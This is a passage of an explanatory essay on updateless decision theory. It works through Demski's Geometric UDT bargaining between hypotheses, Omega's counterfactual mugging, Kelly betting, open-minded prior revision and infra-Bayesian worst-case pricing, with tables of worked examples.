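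| Policy | Value on the rainbow hypothesis | Value on the puppy hypothesis | Gains over the updateful policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each world makes its own good (updateful) | 60 | 60 | 0 and 0 |
| Each world makes the other's good | 100 | 100 | +40 and +40 |
| Always make rainbows | 160 | 0 | +100 and −60 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 160 | −60 and +100 |

The agent swaps, because swapping gives a product of 1,600 and each of the last two policies makes one hypothesis worse off, which isn't allowed. The ban on negative gains is necessary because, as a commenter on *Geometric UDT* pointed out, two losses multiply to a positive number. A machine that made nothing would have gains of −60 and −60, and their product of 3,600 would beat the swap.

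An equally weighted sum would also choose the swap, but its choice depends on how we compare the two scales. If each puppy counted for three times as much, always making puppies would be worth 240 on average and swapping 200. With bargaining, tripling one scale triples every product, so the choice stays the same. We therefore don't need to decide how much a puppy on one hypothesis is worth in rainbows on another.

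The swap may still look strange to anyone living with the result. People who value puppies get a universe full of rainbows, just as they did under the weighted sum. They gain only because they also care about the puppies the machine would have made in the other world.

### What the agent pays Omega

*Geometric UDT* is about values and does not calculate what any bet is worth, so the calculations that follow are not Demski's. In Omega's game with a digit of pi, we can treat "even" and "odd" as separate hypotheses. An updateful agent refuses to pay once it has calculated the digit, so the disagreement point is $0 under both hypotheses.

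| Game | Policy | Gain if the digit is even | Gain if the digit is odd | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omega asks for $10 only if the digit is even | Pay | −$10 | +$100 | Refuses |
| Omega asks for $10 whatever the parity | Always pay | +$90 | +$90 | Pays |

The agent refuses in the first game because the side that benefits has nothing to offer the side that pays, a point Demski made about a single mugging in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). The refusal is consistent with a fair prior that gives "odd" a weight of at most 1/11, although the agent's credence in "odd" was ½.

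Now suppose the agent has a single hypothesis on which Omega is honest and the digit is equally likely to be even or odd. The agent takes an ordinary average within a hypothesis, so it will pay up to $100, as under ordinary UDT. Two agents with the same credences can therefore have betting prices of $0 and $100 if they divide their priors into hypotheses differently.

The same happens with an ordinary ticket. In the barometer case, a predictor's reward raised the price of the rain ticket from 0.75 to 0.90. If "falls" and "does not fall" are separate hypotheses, the price returns to 0.75. Compared with the updateful policy, the agent would do worse on "falls" by buying at any higher price or refusing at any lower one. The correction K/P(o) in the price formula disappears, whether K is a reward or a fine. The agent still makes ordinary bets, since the updateful policy already includes them.

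The correction can return if another offer lets the hypotheses trade. Suppose Omega asks for $10 if the digit is odd and q dollars if it is even. In both cases, Omega pays $100 times the probability that the agent would have paid if the parity had been different. If the agent always pays after "odd" and pays with probability x after "even", its gains are 100 − qx on "even" and 100x − 10 on "odd". The product of these gains is largest at x = 50/q + 1/20, or at x = 1 if that formula gives more than 1.

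| Request q if the digit is even | Probability x of paying it | Gain on "even" | Gain on "odd" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1 | $90 | $90 |
| $50 | 1 | $50 | $90 |
| $100 | 0.55 | $45 | $45 |
| $200 | 0.30 | $40 | $20 |
| $1,000 | 0.10 | $0 | $0 |

An agent that weights the two parities equally and adds them up would pay any request up to $100 and refuse anything higher. The bargaining agent always pays requests up to about $53, then pays less often as the request rises, without a cut-off. It sometimes pays even $200, because it needs to offer something on "odd" in return for the $10 that it gives up there.

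### How finely to divide the prior

With only one hypothesis, Geometric UDT is ordinary UDT. If every possible world is a separate hypothesis, the agent departs from the updateful policy only when doing so doesn't lower utility in any world. Most ways of dividing a prior into hypotheses fall between these extremes, and Demski doesn't say which is right.

He suggests making the division matter less by weighting each hypothesis by its probability, which in a product means raising each gain to the power of that probability. Suppose the agent splits the rainbow hypothesis in two according to the colour of a distant star. The plain product then counts the gain on rainbows twice, and the agent moves from the swap to a policy worth about 102.7 on rainbows and 95.6 on puppies. With weights, the gain in each half has an exponent of ¼. Multiplying the two factors restores the original exponent of ½,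 so the agent stays with the swap.

The weights also give the agent's credences more influence. If the rainbow hypothesis has a probability of 0.7, an agent maximizing the weighted sum makes rainbows everywhere, which is worth 160 under the rainbow hypothesis and 0 under the puppy hypothesis. An agent maximizing the weighted product makes rainbows throughout the puppy world but in only 8% of the rainbow world, for values of 104.8 and 92 respectively.

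The best policy under this method does not depend on the unit used to measure gains, because measuring a gain in cents instead of dollars multiplies the product by the same factor for every policy. A commenter worried that the method favours improbable hypotheses when gains are below 1, since 0.5 to the power 0.1 is about 0.93 and 0.5 to the power 0.9 is only about 0.54. But whether a gain is below 1 depends on the unit, so this does not affect which policy is chosen.

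Changing the weights cannot help when the hypotheses are divided into those that gain from paying and those that lose. If "even" is a separate hypothesis, no exponents make the agent pay in the one-sided game. The same problem arises with the bookmaker who poses as Omega and picks only even digits. An agent that maximizes a weighted sum pays unless the bookmaker is very likely, but the bargaining agent refuses even if the bookmaker's probability is one in a million, which seems far too cautious. The agent could avoid this by putting the bookmaker and Omega in a single hypothesis about who is asking, but then it needs a reason to group them while keeping puppies and rainbows separate.

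### What each hypothesis has without a deal

The result also depends on the disagreement point. In a toy calculation from *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, the agent starts with $500, and Omega asks for $100 up to five times, always about the same coin toss. For each payment, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 if the coin had landed the other way. Demski multiplies together the agent's final wealth under the two outcomes of the toss.

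| Times the agent pays | Wealth if the agent benefits | Wealth if the agent pays | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

If the agent maximizes the product of the two sides' total wealth, it pays twice and then stops, whereas a weighted sum would have it pay all five times. Multiplying total wealth assumes that both sides would have nothing without a deal. If the disagreement point is instead the updateful policy, each side already has $500, so any payment is a loss for one of them and the agent never pays.

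Kelly betting, a rule for choosing stakes, uses the same kind of product. Suppose someone has $100 and a credence of 0.6 that a coin will land heads, and can bet on either side at even odds. Putting all $100 on heads has the highest expected value, $120, but leaves them with nothing if the coin lands tails. They could instead split the money between two possible future selves, $60 to the one who sees heads and $40 to the one who sees tails, with each betting its share on the result it will see. The bets partly cancel, leaving the Kelly stake of $20 on heads.

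Kelly's rule gives the same stake by maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. For a stake of x on heads, this is

0.6 log(100 + x) + 0.4 log(100 − x)

which has its maximum at x = 20. It is also the logarithm of a product of the wealth of the two selves, weighted by their probabilities, with a disagreement point of $0. Without the weights, the product (100 + x)(100 − x) would be largest at a stake of nothing, whatever the bettor believed about the coin.

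Geometric UDT can match Kelly's rule or differ from it, depending on which updateful policy it starts from. An updateful agent that maximises expected money stakes all $100 on heads. Any smaller stake would leave it poorer after heads, so no bargain is possible and Geometric UDT also bets everything. An updateful agent that uses Thompson sampling stakes everything on heads with probability 0.6 and everything on tails with probability 0.4. It averages $120 after heads and $80 after tails, the same amounts that Kelly's stake guarantees.

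### Whether the weighted sum was right

Slepnev had questioned whether anything beyond ordinary UDT was needed when he discussed the 2024 post with Demski. In his example, one of two envelopes contains $100 and opening the other costs $10,000. A long calculation would show which envelope contains the $100. An ordinary updateless agent does the calculation and opens that envelope, or leaves both closed if it has no time. Demski replied that this works only if the hypotheses are not nosy.

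Demski told the commenter who defended the all-rainbow policy that people would know the bargain was better by their true values, whatever those were. He compared this to a statistical method that is reliable whatever the true frequency in a population is.

The guarantee holds against the updateful policy but not against the weighted sum. With fully nosy hypotheses, the comparison is as follows:

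| | If people value puppies | If people value rainbows |
|---|---|---|
| Bargain | 90 | 100 |
| Weighted sum | 0 | 200 |

The bargain is better only if people value puppies. If we counted only what happens in people's own world, it would be at least as good whether or not they value puppies, but then the hypotheses would not be nosy, and a weighted sum would already have given people what they value. The case for bargaining therefore has to rest on a judgement about risk or fairness, that ending up with nothing is worse than missing out on an extra 100. Demski mentions one possible basis for this judgement, a kind of uncertainty about values that the agent does not express as probabilities, but does not develop it.

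### Hypotheses that are exact opposites

Demski himself raises another problem, which occurs when two hypotheses are exact opposites. Suppose we add two hypotheses to the swap case, one on which butterflies are good and one on which they are equally bad. Swapping rainbows for puppies leaves the number of butterflies unchanged, so the product of gains is 40 × 40 × 0 × 0 = 0, the same as for no deal. The agent therefore has no reason to swap, although two hypotheses would gain and none would lose. A policy that changed the number of butterflies would make one of the two butterfly hypotheses worse off.

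A simple repair for this case is to leave out of the product any hypothesis that has nothing to gain from any acceptable policy, while still requiring that the hypothesis not lose. The repair fails if every hypothesis has an exact opposite, because any change from the updateful policy then makes some hypothesis worse off, so the agent has to follow that policy. Demski expects this to be common with machine learning systems, which tend to include a very broad range of hypotheses. He suggests bargaining only within a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it very probably includes what people value. The agent would then need a way to choose the coalition, and hypotheses outside it would no longer be protected from losses.

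### Thinking of new hypotheses

Bargaining takes the list of hypotheses as given, whereas open-minded updatelessness lets the agent add to it. Macé and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Chicken. Alice sees whether the other driver swerves before she decides, but he has already predicted her policy. If he expects her to drive straight whatever he does, he swerves. She gets 0 if only he swerves, −1 if only she does, and −10 if neither does. Her best policy is therefore to always drive straight.

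The other driver then does not swerve, and it occurs to Alice for the first time that some drivers are reckless and never swerve. A closed-minded updateless agent would stick to its plan. An open-minded one asks what prior probability p it should have given to reckless drivers. Under this revised prior, always driving straight is worth −10p and swerving when the other driver does not is worth −1, so Alice should swerve if p is above 1/10.

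Alice revises her prior but does not update it on what she has just seen. If she did update, she would be sure that the other driver is reckless, because an ordinary driver who predicted that she would always drive straight would have swerved. If her revised p is only 0.05, she still drives straight into the crash, because at the outset that policy was worth −0.5 and swerving was worth −1.

If p is above 1/10, an ordinary driver can exploit Alice. He drives straight so that she will think of reckless drivers and swerve, and she gets −1 where a closed-minded agent would have got 0. Macé and colleagues also define a version that ignores a new possibility whenever considering it would expose the agent to this kind of exploitation. They prefer the exploitable version. If p is ½, always driving straight is worth −5 by Alice's own revised prior.

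They do not say how to choose the revised prior. One popular rule keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old hypotheses, but thinking of a new possibility can be a reason to change those ratios. In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one of the three added that an agent could revise its prior after reflecting on how to set priors in general.

Revising a prior changes an agent's bets less than bargaining does. Suppose an agent had considered only an honest Omega, then thinks of the bookmaker who picks even digits and decides it should have given him a probability of ½. The most it will pay falls from $100 to $33.33, so it still pays $10. If it instead treated the bookmaker as a separate hypothesis under Geometric UDT, it would pay nothing.

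Demski's 2024 post gives another reason to revise priors. An agent needs a broad prior to learn from experience, but a broad prior includes strange worlds. One is Lizard World, where lizards reward agents whose policy on Earth is updateful. Suppose the prior gives Lizard World a probability of 1/1000. Paying Omega gains $45 on average in the other worlds, so a lizard reward above $44,955 would make an updateless agent refuse to pay. The agent will keep refusing however sure it becomes that it lives on Earth.

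A commenter replied that other lizards might reward the opposite behaviour and cancel this out. Demski accepted that he had overstated the problem but doubted that everything would cancel. He considers a condition called Eventual Learning, under which the agent's prior takes in each observation after some delay. The agent stops caring about the lizards once its prior includes enough evidence that it is on Earth.

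An agent that satisfies Eventual Learning must sometimes act against its original prior. Suppose Omega asks for $100 every week because of a single coin toss, and would have paid $10,000 every week had the coin landed the other way. By the original prior, each extra week of paying is worth $4,950, but the agent must eventually stop. Demski considers the objection that such an agent ignores good reasons. He replies that a reason that comes from the prior is good only if the prior is good, and that we are still finding out which prior to use. Even so, he does not insist that rationality requires Eventual Learning.

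He also hoped that bargaining would limit the influence of greedy hypotheses like Lizard World, but it increases their influence when the updateful policy is the disagreement point. The lizards already reward that policy, so paying Omega would make the agent worse off on the lizard hypothesis. An agent using Geometric UDT therefore won't pay, however small the lizards' reward or the probability of the lizard hypothesis. Adding lizards that prefer the opposite policy doesn't cancel this effect, because a gain on one hypothesis does not make up for a loss on another.

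### Planning for the worst case

*Geometric UDT* suggests that the hypotheses could instead be candidates for the correct prior. Suppose one candidate gives tails a probability of 0.3 and another gives it 0.45, and Omega asks for q dollars after heads. Under a candidate that gives tails probability t, paying is worth 100t − q(1 − t). The bargaining agent pays only if this value is at least zero under both candidates. The most it will pay is therefore determined by the lower probability, and is 100 × 0.3/0.7, or about $42.86.

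Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, gives the same price in a different way. Kosoy explained on the podcast AXRP that it is for agents whose hypotheses are all too simple to describe the world fully. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. For example, a hypothesis about a sequence of bits might fix every second bit as 0 and leave the others open. The agent calculates a policy's expected value under the worst distribution in each set, then averages these values across hypotheses using its prior. If its only hypothesis puts the probability of tails anywhere from 0.3 to 0.45, the worst case is 0.3 and it pays up to $42.86.

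Treating "even" and "odd" as separate hypotheses has opposite effects in infra-Bayesianism and geometric UDT. An infra-Bayesian agent that separates them averages −$10 and $100 and pays Omega. If it has a single hypothesis that allows every probability of "even" from 0 to 1, its worst case is −$10 and it refuses. Geometric UDT refuses when the hypotheses are separate and pays when a single hypothesis gives each parity a probability of ½.

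An infra-Bayesian agent that simply updated every distribution in its set would change its mind after seeing heads, as an updateful agent does. To prevent this, Kosoy and Appel attach two numbers to each distribution, a constant that records expected utility in the worlds the agent has ruled out and a multiplier that records the prior probability of what it has seen. In the price formula, K is how much buying changes the constant, and P(o) is the multiplier. An agent that tracks both numbers can update on the coin and still pay Omega.
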